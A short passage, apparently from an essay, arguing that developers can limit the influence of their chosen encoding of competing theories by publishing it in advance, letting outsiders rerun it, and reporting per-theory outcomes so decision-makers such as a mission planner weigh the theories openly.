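Developers can still limit the power this choice gives them. They can fix and publish the encoding before they know which latent questions people will ask, and let outsiders run the system with a different encoding. When a decision depends on how probability is split between the theories, they can report what follows from each theory and leave the odds to the people responsible for the decision. A mission planner would then see that packing more food saves lives if A is true and wastes money if B is true, and would have to decide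 openly how much weight to give B, in which the crew no longer exist.
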